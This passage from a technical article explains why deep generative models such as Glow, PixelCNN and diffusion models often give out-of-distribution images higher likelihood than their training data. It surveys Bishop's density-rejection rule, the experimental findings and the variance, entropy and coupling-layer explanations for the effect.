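# Hybrid generative-discriminative models and the failure of likelihood as an outlier score

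## Why a classifier needs a model of its inputs

A hybrid generative-discriminative model is a machine-learning model that predicts the class y of an input x, such as the animal in a photograph, and also estimates how common inputs like x are in its training data. The prediction is a conditional probability, p(y|x), and a model that learns only this is called discriminative. The estimate is a probability density, p(x), and a model that learns it is called generative because it can usually generate new inputs. Most neural-network classifiers are purely discriminative.

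The usual reason for adding p(x) is to detect outliers, also called out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data. A classifier trained on cats and dogs has to divide its probability between cat and dog even when the picture shows a bus. The density that a trained model assigns to an input is called the likelihood of that input. It should be low for the bus, and the system can then decline to classify the picture. In practice, however, deep density models often assign higher likelihood to outliers than to their training data.

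### What p(y|x) leaves out

By Bayes' theorem, p(y|x) = p(x|y)p(y)/p(x). Here p(x|y) is the density of inputs within class y, and p(y) is the class's prior probability, its share of the data. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, describes the denominator as a normalising factor that makes the class probabilities sum to one. p(y|x) therefore depends only on the ratios of p(x|y)p(y) between classes. If an input is a million times rarer under every class, the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor and p(y|x) does not change.

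Bishop also works out the simplest case, with a one-dimensional input x and two classes that follow Gaussian distributions of equal variance. The probability of the first class given x is 1/(1 + exp(−a)), where the logit a is a linear function of x. If the class means are +1 and −1, the variance is 1 and the priors are equal, the logit is 2x.

| Input x | Logit | Confidence in the likelier class | Density p(x) |
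|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.242 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.226 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.999999998 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

An input of x = 10 lies nine standard deviations from the nearer class mean, yet the classifier assigns it to the first class with probability close to 1. That is correct if x must belong to one of the two classes, but an input this far from both means may belong to neither.

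A common safeguard is to refuse to answer when the highest class probability is below some threshold. Bishop recommends this for regions where the classes overlap, and it makes sense there, but it doesn't help with outliers. With a threshold of 0.9, the classifier in the table would reject every input between about −1.1 and 1.1, roughly half of all normal inputs, but would accept the outlier at 10.

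### Confidence along a ray

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very large class of deep networks behaves no better than linear models, despite being nonlinear. The units of a ReLU network compute max(0, t), the rectified linear function. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

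The proof follows a ray from the origin through an input x, consisting of the points tx for growing t. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one cannot re-enter it. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class k is t(v_k · x) + a_k, with v_k and a_k fixed, so the gap between any two logits grows linearly with t. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them, therefore gives the leading class a probability that tends to 1. The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in a region. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak, and an ordinary trained network seems unlikely to violate it. Dividing the logits by a constant "temperature", a standard way to reduce a classifier's confidence, only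 slows the convergence to 1.

The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded and an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues tested how much scaling is needed in practice by taking images of uniform noise and scaling them up until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. When they projected the scaled images back into the valid range, the networks still assigned more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of them. A CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to give flat predictions on noise needed a median factor of 45.3, but still reached 99.9% confidence.

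The problem is milder for ordinary outliers. The standard CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.949 on its own test images, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.825 on smoothed noise. Confidence therefore carries some information about how unusual an input is, but an adversary can defeat it. A search near each noise image found variants with a mean confidence of 1.000.

Some classifiers do become less confident far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points. Far from all the data, every bump fades to zero, so the logits become equal and the confidence falls to 1/K for K classes. Even this would not fully solve the problem, because confidence can be low either when an input is unlike the training data or when it is ambiguous between classes. At x = 0 in the table, confidence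 is at its minimum but density is at its maximum, so the input is ambiguous but ordinary. p(y|x) alone can't be used to distinguish it from an unusual input.

### Bishop's rejection rule

The missing information is p(x), which is a factor of the joint distribution p(x, y) = p(y|x)p(x). In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) noted that companies were slow to adopt neural networks because it was hard to show that a network would stay reliable in routine use, and that inputs unlike the training data were an important source of error. Bishop studied how the novelty of an input relates to the reliability of the network's output, and demonstrated a quantitative measure of novelty on the monitoring of pipelines that carry a mixture of oil, water and gas.

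Others worked on the same problem in those years. *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis* describes a classifier for a NASA task that used kernel densities and mixture models to reject faults it had not been trained on. In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) fitted a density to "normal" medical signals and used it to detect epileptic seizures.

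Later work takes from Bishop the rule of rejecting x whenever p(x) falls below a threshold τ. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, give the intuition that where the density is low, the classifier probably saw too few examples to make a reliable decision. Their later paper, *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*, gives a version for deep networks. It sets τ a little below the lowest density of any training example, and for a rejected input it returns p(y), the overall class proportions, instead of p(y|x). In the two-class example, a threshold of 0.001 rejects inputs beyond about ±4.25, which include x = 10 but fewer than one normal input in a thousand.

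Whether low density is the right criterion for outliers depends on where they come from. Let p_out(x) be the density of outliers. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ranking inputs by the ratio p_out(x)/p(x) catches the most outliers at every rate of false alarms. If outliers are spread uniformly, p_out(x) is constant, so this ranking is the same as ranking by low density. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, credit Bishop with the argument for the reject-or-accept decision and extend it to the whole ranking.

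Rejecting inputs whose density falls below a threshold is optimal if outliers are uniformly distributed, which is an assumption about data that nobody has seen. Real outliers are seldom uniform. Photographs of house numbers, for example, occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and if that part has high density under the model, the rule fails however well the model fits. Whether outliers are uniform also depends on how one measures the input. Järve and colleagues illustrate this with a smooth change of scale that keeps all points in the same order but reverses which of two points has the higher density. Outliers that are uniform over pixel values will not be uniform over the features inside a network, so a density threshold in one space can reject different inputs from a threshold in the other.

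### Earlier hybrids

Most early work on combining the two kinds of model aimed instead at better classification from few labels. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compared logistic regression, which fits p(y|x) directly, with naive Bayes, which fits a density for each class and applies Bayes' theorem. Logistic regression had the lower error with unlimited data, but naive Bayes could approach its own, higher limit with much less data, so it could be more accurate on small training sets. Xue and Titterington ran further experiments in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"* and doubted that training set size so reliably determines which classifier does better.

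If each approach has its own strengths, a mixture might do better than either. One early method, in *Classification with Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Models*, trains most of the parameters generatively and a small subset discriminatively. Another maximises a weighted average of the two log-likelihoods, log p(y|x) and log p(x, y). This method sometimes worked, but the average did not correspond to the likelihood of any well-defined model. To address this, Minka (2005) proposed in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training* that "discriminative training" of a generative model is ordinary training of a different model with more parameters.

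In *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models*, Lasserre, Bishop and Minka (2006) use two copies of the parameters, θ for the classifier and θ′ for the density, so that the likelihood is p(y|x, θ)p(x|θ′). A prior distribution ties the copies together. Forcing them to be equal gives the original generative model, while leaving them independent gives a purely discriminative one, because the density then has no influence on the classifier. A Gaussian penalty on the distance between θ and θ′ gives models between these extremes, in which unlabelled inputs can help the classifier through θ′.

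Bishop and Lasserre (2007), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, show the effect on a toy problem with two classes of 200 points each, where only two points per class are labelled. The true classes are elongated, but the model assumes they are round. The purely generative fit puts the boundary at right angles to the correct one because it models the density with the wrong shape. The purely discriminative fit uses only the four labelled points. Over ten runs, a blend of the two gave the best accuracy. The blend helps the classifier precisely because the density model is wrong, but Bishop's rule for detecting outliers needs an accurate density.

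### Families of density model

The density models in later sections differ in how they define p(x), and in whether one can compute it exactly.

A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of Gaussian densities, p(x) = Σ w_k N(x; μ_k, Σ_k), where component k has weight w_k, mean μ_k and covariance matrix Σ_k. A mixture with one component per class, like the two-class example above, is a hybrid model because Bayes' theorem gives p(y|x) from the same parameters.

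Autoregressive models factor the probability of an input using the chain rule, p(x) = Π p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}). They predict each pixel or word from the ones before it and multiply the resulting probabilities. PixelCNN is the autoregressive image model that appears most often below.

A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that maps an input to simple noise of the same dimension, usually a standard Gaussian. Its density follows from the change-of-variables formula:

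log p(x) = log p_noise(f(x)) + log |det J_f(x)|

J_f is the matrix of partial derivatives of f, and its determinant measures how much f expands or contracts a small volume around x. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) explains that the probability inside that volume has to stay the same. So if f spreads a tiny neighbourhood of x over a larger one, the density at x must be higher than the noise density at f(x). Glow, a flow for images, is central to the next section.

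A variational autoencoder models the input x as generated from a hidden variable z with few dimensions, so that p(x) = ∫ p(x|z)p(z) dz. This integral is too hard to compute, so a second network, q(z|x), approximates the distribution of z given x. Training maximises the average of log p(x, z) − log q(z|x) under q, which is a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

Diffusion models add Gaussian noise to an input in many small steps and train a network to predict the noise, so that the process can be run backwards to turn noise into data. The prediction error gives a lower bound on log p(x). Järve and colleagues also describe a slower method that treats the reverse process as a differential equation and integrates along it to compute the likelihood to any desired accuracy.

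An energy-based model is the least constrained, because any network that outputs a single number E(x) defines a density p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, where Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs. Z is usually unknown, which complicates training. Bishop's rule still works without it, because Z is the same for every x, so −E(x) ranks inputs in the same order as log p(x).

### Metrics and data sets

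Researchers usually state the likelihood of an image in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x)/D, where D is the number of input values, so a lower score means a higher likelihood. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and a model that treated all 256 levels of each value as equally likely would score 8. For such an image, a difference of only 0.1 bits per dimension adds up to 307 bits, a factor of 2³⁰⁷ in density. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1, so researchers usually add a little noise to the whole-number pixel values during training, which brings the model's output closer to the probability of the actual image.

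The standard measure of an outlier score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the score ranks a random outlier as more anomalous than a random normal input. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is inverted. AUROC is convenient because it needs no choice of threshold, but this can also make a method look better than it is. When Hein and colleagues used the confidence of their standard CIFAR-10 network to detect house numbers, the AUROC was 0.850. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the network also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

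Five image sets recur in the literature. MNIST contains handwritten digits and FashionMNIST contains clothing, both as greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of object, including dogs, horses and trucks, and SVHN contains house numbers photographed from the street, both at 32 × 32 pixels. CelebA contains celebrity faces. A typical experiment trains a density model on one set and measures how well its likelihood separates that set's test images from those of another set with the same dimensions. Most often, the model is trained on FashionMNIST and tested against MNIST, or trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN.

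## The finding that outliers can receive higher likelihood

Bishop's rule relies on a density model giving outliers lower likelihood than inputs like its training data. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* and found that deep models of images often assign much higher likelihood to the outliers.

### Likelihoods under Glow

Most of their experiments used a version of Glow, the normalizing flow for images, small enough to fit on one graphics processor. They trained separate copies on different data sets and measured the average bits per dimension of various images, where a lower value means higher likelihood.

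| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training | 2.902 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test | 1.833 |
| SVHN | SVHN, test | 2.057 |
| MNIST | MNIST, test | 1.262 |

The CIFAR-10 model gives images of house numbers a log-likelihood 1.075 bits per dimension higher than it gives CIFAR-10 test images. Over 3,072 dimensions, the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, so the density of a typical house number is around 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. For the FashionMNIST model, the gap in favour of handwritten digits is 1.125 bits per dimension, or 882 bits over 784 dimensions.

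Overfitting can't explain gaps of this size, since the CIFAR-10 model's scores on training and test images differ by only 0.078 bits per dimension. The model also wasn't unusually poor, since its score of 3.46 on CIFAR-10 is close to the full-sized Glow's 3.35. The model trained on SVHN scores only 0.332 bits per dimension better on house numbers than the CIFAR-10 model does, so house numbers have high likelihood under both.

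Histograms of the log-likelihoods showed that the whole SVHN distribution had shifted upwards, so the higher average was not due to a few extreme images. The same happened with a Glow trained on CelebA and tested on SVHN. A Glow trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, gave higher likelihood to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a companion to CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) than to ImageNet images. The gap was large for SVHN and modest for the other two.

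The failure also occurs in generative models other than flows. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, which have little in common mathematically, gave higher likelihood to MNIST after training on FashionMNIST, and to SVHN after training on CIFAR-10.

The effect depends, however, on which dataset is used for training and which supplies the outliers. A Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihood than house numbers, and a Glow trained on MNIST gave FashionMNIST images lower likelihood than digits. Both results are what Bishop's rule requires, so the rule would have seemed to work if only these two pairings had been tested.

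### Constant images and the volume term

Nalisnick and colleagues also scored two kinds of artificial image. Under the CIFAR-10 model, a uniformly grey image needed only 0.589 bits per dimension, far fewer than any of the real data sets, while random noise needed 15.773. Under the FashionMNIST model, the figures were 0.339 for a uniformly black image and 8.686 for noise. A likelihood threshold therefore rejects noise easily, but any threshold low enough to admit ordinary photographs also admits the grey image.

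The researchers separated the CIFAR-10 model's log-likelihood into its two terms. SVHN had a slightly lower noise term, log p_noise(f(x)), than CIFAR-10, as expected of outliers, but a much higher volume term, the log-determinant. This suggested that the volume term caused SVHN's higher likelihood.

To check, they trained a version of Glow whose coupling layers could shift values but not rescale them. This makes the determinant the same for every image, so the volume term cannot affect the ranking. SVHN still had higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 training images. With Gaussian noise and a constant volume term, higher likelihood means that f(x) lies closer to the origin, so this flow must have mapped the SVHN house numbers closer to the origin than the photographs it was trained on.

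Stopping training early would not have removed the gap, because the likelihood curves for SVHN and CIFAR-10 never crossed during training. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models with different initial parameters also left the gap almost unchanged. Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate formula in which the gap comes from SVHN's lower pixel variance. They did not conclude that the models were defective, but they advised against relying on likelihood to recognise unfamiliar inputs until researchers understood it better.

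### Concurrent reports

Two other groups found the same problem at about the same time. Choi and Jang reported it for Glow in the first version of a paper that became Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), *WAIC, but Why?*. Their single Glow model, trained on CIFAR-10, had an AUROC of 0.075 on SVHN, so a random house number had a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 image 92.5% of the time. A variational autoencoder trained on FashionMNIST failed less severely on MNIST, with an AUROC of 0.423.

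Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) tested PixelCNN++, a refinement of PixelCNN, in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. After training on CIFAR-10, the model had an AUROC of 0.158 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. A threshold set to catch 95% of the SVHN images would also have rejected 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 images. The result depended heavily on the outliers. AUROC was 0.524 on CIFAR-100 (little better than guessing), 0.748 on photographs of places, and 1.000 on Gaussian noise.

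Reversing the score to reject inputs with high likelihood would raise the AUROC from 0.158 to 0.842, but it would also rank Gaussian noise as more normal than every real photograph. The reversed score would also fail for a model trained on SVHN, where the original ranking is right. Choosing the direction requires knowing what the outliers look like, which the density model was supposed to make unnecessary.

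Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, examined whether variety in the training data causes outliers to receive high likelihood. FashionMNIST mixes shoes, bags and shirts, while the usual noise distribution of a flow or autoencoder has a single peak, so the model may have to stretch this peak across the gaps between classes. Using a distribution with several well-separated peaks instead did lower the likelihood of outliers. But models with a single peak still gave MNIST high likelihood when trained only on trousers or only on sneakers. This surprised the researchers, since such a model has no gaps between classes to cover.

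### Persistence in newer models

Image models have improved greatly since 2018, but the failure persists. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, tested a flow trained by flow matching, a recent method in which a network learns to transform noise into data along a continuous path. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested a residual flow, which stacks invertible layers that each make a limited change to their input. The table gives the AUROC of the uncorrected likelihood in these tests and the earlier ones.

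| Study | Model | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CelebA | SVHN against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Glow | 0.075 | 0.756 | – |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | 0.158 | – | – |
| Bomatter and colleagues | Flow matching | 0.105 | 0.496 | 0.980 |
| Kim and Yoon | Residual flow | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.997 |

The training set comes first in each heading. All four models fail badly on SVHN after training on CIFAR-10, but the two that researchers also tested in the reverse direction do almost perfectly there. Results for faces range from useless to moderately good. The other standard failure, on MNIST after training on FashionMNIST, does not occur in every model. The residual flow had an AUROC of 0.880 on that test, so it usually ranked the digits correctly.

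Diffusion models can also give outliers higher likelihood. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, trained one on FashionMNIST and found that it gave higher likelihood to MNIST images than to FashionMNIST images. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) reports that even within the CIFAR-10 test set, autoregressive models, flows and diffusion models often give the highest likelihood to the same images, which tend to have smooth backgrounds and little fine detail.

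*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) describes the same problem outside images, in electrical recordings of brain activity. Resampling the recordings made them look smoother and raised their likelihood above that of normal ones, and the strongest resampling raised it most. Segments with completely flat channels also had high likelihood, which is worrying for a medical system because a flat channel may mean that an electrode has failed.

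### Tabular data

The failure seems to be rare in tabular data, where each input is a row of measurements such as the details of a bank transaction. Choi and colleagues found early evidence of this when they trained a variational autoencoder only on normal credit card transactions. Its likelihood detected fraud with an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.991 for a classifier trained on labelled examples of fraud.

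Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, ran a much broader test on all 47 tabular data sets in ADBench, a standard collection for anomaly detection. They compared the likelihood from NICE, a simple flow, with 13 other detectors. For each data set, they trained on half of the normal rows and tested on the remaining normal rows and all the anomalies.

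The flow had the highest mean AUROC, at 0.858, ahead of 0.836 for the best competitor. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one data set, yeast, where it was 0.465. Eight of the 13 other detectors also scored below 0.5 on yeast, and the best reached only 0.632, so the data set is hard for almost any method. The mean scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each method's settings to maximise its average AUROC on these same data sets. Since all the methods were tuned this way, it does not obviously favour the flow.

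Kim and colleagues argue that a low AUROC alone should not count as the counterintuitive failure seen in images, since the outliers may be hard for any method to detect. Under their definition, the likelihood fails only if more than a fraction β of the other detectors beat it, and every detector that beats it does so by more than a margin γ. They tried values of β from 8/13 to 12/13 and of γ from 0.3 to 0.6, and no tabular data set met this definition.

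The second condition is very lenient, because the flow passes if even one competitor beats it by only a tiny margin. On yeast the narrowest margin was 0.0002. But the conclusion does not depend on this leniency, because the largest lead any detector had over the flow on the 47 data sets was 0.166, whereas good detectors lead by more than 0.8 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

One proposed reason is the number of dimensions. Most of the tabular data sets have fewer than 100 features, while a small colour image has 3,072. If the features are independent, the log-likelihood is a sum with one term per feature, so a slight advantage for outliers in each term adds up. Suppose this advantage averages a tenth of a standard deviation per feature. The total advantage grows in proportion to the number of features, but the random spread grows only with its square root. With 20 features, the AUROC would be about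 0.38, which could be mistaken for the result of a hard data set, but with 3,072 features it would be below 0.0001.

To test the effect of dimension, Kim and colleagues compressed images to fewer components before fitting a flow. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. In the reverse direction, where likelihood works, it fell from 0.993 to 0.862. Using fewer dimensions moved both results closer to chance (0.5), but outliers in the first test still tended to receive higher likelihood with 30 components, so dimension can't be the whole explanation.

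The other proposed reason is that neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, while the columns of a table usually measure different things. The researchers estimated each data set's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary. It was at most 2% of the number of pixels in four image sets, but 39% to 81% of the number of features in four tabular examples. This fits their results on feature vectors derived from images and text. The flow outperformed all the other deep detectors on nine of the ten sets, even though the image features they examined had 512 dimensions. Its AUROC ranged from 0.953 on CIFAR-10 features to 0.501 on film reviews, so avoiding inversion did not guarantee useful detection.

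### High density without samples

The finding is stranger because a density model can also generate data. If a model trained on CIFAR-10 gives high likelihood to the house numbers in SVHN, one would expect it to generate some, but *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) notes that samples from such a model never look like SVHN. Kamkari and colleagues treat this as the second half of the paradox. They found that a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave its own samples notably lower likelihood than it gave outliers. A poor fit to real clothing images cannot explain those low scores, because the samples come from exactly the distribution that the flow defines.

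The two observations are compatible because likelihood is a density. The probability of generating an image from some region is roughly the density there multiplied by the region's volume, and in thousands of dimensions volumes can differ enormously. The CIFAR-10 model assigns house numbers a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher than that of CIFAR-10 images. But a region that is 2.1 times narrower in each of 3,072 dimensions has about 2³³⁰⁰ times less volume, which cancels the difference in density. If the region of house numbers is any narrower than that, the model will almost never generate one. This does not explain why training on photographs of animals and vehicles produces such high density around house numbers.

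## Why simple images score high: variance, entropy and local pixel statistics

When likelihood fails on a pair of data sets, the outliers are usually the simpler images, such as handwritten digits for a model trained on clothing, or house numbers for a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. Researchers have tried to explain why simplicity raises likelihood in terms of pixel variance, entropy, the way flows process neighbouring pixels, and the thinness of the region that simple images occupy.

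### Pixel variance

Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-likelihood near a point x₀ by a quadratic function:

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + g · (x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀)

Here g is the gradient of the log-likelihood at x₀ and H is its matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. Now average this over the outliers, average it over the training distribution, and subtract the second result from the first. The constant cancels. If the two distributions have the same mean and x₀ is that mean, the gradient term vanishes too, which leaves

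½ Tr[H(Σ_out − Σ_train)]

where Σ_out and Σ_train are the covariance matrices and Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Near a peak of the density H is negative, so the expression is positive when the outliers have lower variance. Such outliers stay closer to the peak.

The researchers worked out H for the constant-volume version of Glow, in which only the noise term affects the ranking. For SVHN, the variances of the three colour channels, summed over all pixel positions, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6. For CIFAR-10 they are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1. The predicted advantage of SVHN is therefore

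(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2s²

where s² is the variance of the noise distribution and the α's depend on the network's weights. This cannot be negative whatever the weights are, which would explain why neither averaging five models nor stopping training early removed the gap.

Two further observations support the formula. Moving every pixel value towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance, raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. Of the colour data sets compared, ImageNet has the highest variance and SVHN the lowest, which is consistent with the order of their likelihoods under a Glow trained on ImageNet.

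The derivation is crude, as Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge. The expansion is accurate only near the average image, and most photographs are far from it. The formula holds only for constant-volume flows, and even there it leaves out how the shifts in the coupling layers vary with the input. It also treats pixels as uncorrelated, and it predicts the sign of the gap but not its size. Under a Gaussian density with independent pixels and CIFAR-10's variances, SVHN's lower variances would produce a gap of only about 385 bits per image. The gap measured for the standard Glow was about 3,300 bits, so most of it must have another source.

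### Entropy

A more general account comes from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*. Suppose that outliers follow a distribution Q with density q. For any model density p, one can write log p(x) as log q(x) − log[q(x)/p(x)]. Averaging both terms over the outliers gives

mean log-likelihood = −KL(Q‖p) − H(Q)

H(Q) is the entropy of the outliers. KL(Q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly p describes Q and is zero only when they match. The same identity holds for the training distribution P. The outliers therefore have a higher average log-likelihood than the training data whenever their entropy is lower by more than their divergence is higher. This can happen even if the model fits the training distribution perfectly.

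An example with two Gaussians shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the training data have 3,072 independent dimensions with standard deviation 1, the model is perfect, and the outliers have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.8. The outliers' entropy is lower by 3,072 × ln(1/0.8), or about 685 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits). Their divergence from the model is about 132 nats, so an average outlier has a log-likelihood 553 nats higher than an average training input. If the data sets swap roles, the outliers have 685 nats more entropy and a divergence of 179 nats. Both terms then lower the outliers' log-likelihood, by 864 nats in total. This reproduces the asymmetry between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

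The log-density of a Gaussian is exactly quadratic, so the variance formula gives the same 553 nats here. For images, entropy depends not only on variance but also on how well each pixel can be predicted from the others. A smooth image can contain both very dark and very bright areas and still have low entropy.

Outliers that score higher on average need not score higher in most individual comparisons. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem address this with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean. If the difference in log-likelihood between a random outlier and a random training input has positive mean μ and variance σ², the outlier scores higher with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the Gaussian example σ is about 47 nats, so this probability is at least 0.993 and the AUROC is at most 0.007.

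The identity is correct, but applying it to images requires assuming that SVHN has much lower entropy than CIFAR-10. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure either entropy, which is very hard to do in so many dimensions. If SVHN images have zero density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images, a perfect model would also give them zero density, and the divergence term would be infinite. Real models give them high likelihood, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that imperfect fit may be part of the problem. They also point out that subtracting the log-likelihood under a second model cancels the entropy term on average, which may be why likelihood ratio scores work.

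### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Low entropy raises the outliers' likelihood only if their divergence from the model stays moderate, and it is not obvious why a model of animals and vehicles should describe house numbers tolerably well. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the reason inside the network. They studied Glow and a similar flow called RealNVP, both of which consist mainly of coupling layers. A coupling layer leaves one part of its input unchanged, x_keep, and uses it to transform the rest, x_change:

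y = (x_change + t(x_keep)) · exp(s(x_keep))

A neural network computes the shift t and the log-scale s. The layer adds the sum of the s values to the volume term, so training favours large values of s. But a large s also magnifies x_change + t, and the noise density is low far from zero. The layer can keep both the volume term and the noise density high only if x_change + t is close to zero, so −t must predict x_change well. An image therefore has high likelihood when the layers can predict some of its pixels from the others.

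In a standard flow, some layers split the pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so each pixel can be predicted from its neighbours. A rule such as "a pixel surrounded by black is black" works as well for digits as for clothing. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a small RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST predicted the missing pixels of MNIST digits accurately. The scales were largest in the background and in big patches of a single colour. Simple images have more of these patches, which explains how they can score higher than the training images.

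Kirichenko and colleagues then tried to remove this shortcut, first by splitting images into a top and a bottom half, so that most pixels had no neighbours in the half used for prediction. In a three-layer flow trained on clothing, the first layer predicted the bottom half of a digit poorly, as one would expect. But the second and third layers reconstructed their halves almost perfectly, although the flow had never been trained on digits. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it, which the researchers call co-adaptation.

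One modification, meant to hinder co-adaptation, divided images into quadrants and updated each from the previous one, so that information had to pass through several layers before it returned to its starting point. A flow with this design trained on FashionMNIST gave clothing higher average likelihood than digits. Another modification added a narrow layer, of as few as 10 units, to the network that computes s and t. This lowered the likelihood of the digits and left that of the clothing about the same. Neither change was a complete remedy. In flows trained on CelebA, the narrow layer reduced SVHN's advantage but did not eliminate it.

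The flows had the capacity to tell data sets apart. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained them to maximise likelihood on one data set and minimise it on another, the two separated cleanly. Ordinary training does not reward this separation. The researchers prove that for any bounded density p and any finite list of outliers, there is another density that equals p at every training example but is arbitrarily high at every outlier. One can construct it by keeping p unchanged in tiny balls around the training examples, which hold at most half of the total probability, and moving the rest into even tinier balls around the outliers. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so the choice between them depends on the architecture and the training procedure.

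If flows fail because they model local pixel patterns, they should do better on inputs that describe the content of an image. Kirichenko and colleagues converted each image into 1,792 features with EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and fitted RealNVP to the features. The table compares the AUROC of this model with that of RealNVP fitted to pixels.

| Training set | Outliers | Pixels | Features |
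|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 1.000 |

The features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so the improvement is unlikely to come from lower dimension alone. It does depend on features that EfficientNet learned from a large external set of labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the standard failure case, results improved only from nearly complete inversion to mediocre detection.

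PixelCNN, variational autoencoders and diffusion models have no coupling layers but fail in similar ways, so the analysis of coupling layers cannot fully explain the failure. These models may all give higher likelihood to predictable images. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) reports that diffusion models give the highest density to images that are blurry or look like cartoons, even though the training data contain no cartoons. The density estimates also correlated with the size of the compressed image file. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) reports that a flow called DenseFlow gives very high likelihood to sketches and artistic renditions, which are rare in its training data.

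### High density in thin regions

As the previous section explained, a model can assign high density to images of house numbers and still never generate one if those images occupy a tiny volume. Kamkari and colleagues connect this to simplicity through the number of dimensions a set of images occupies.

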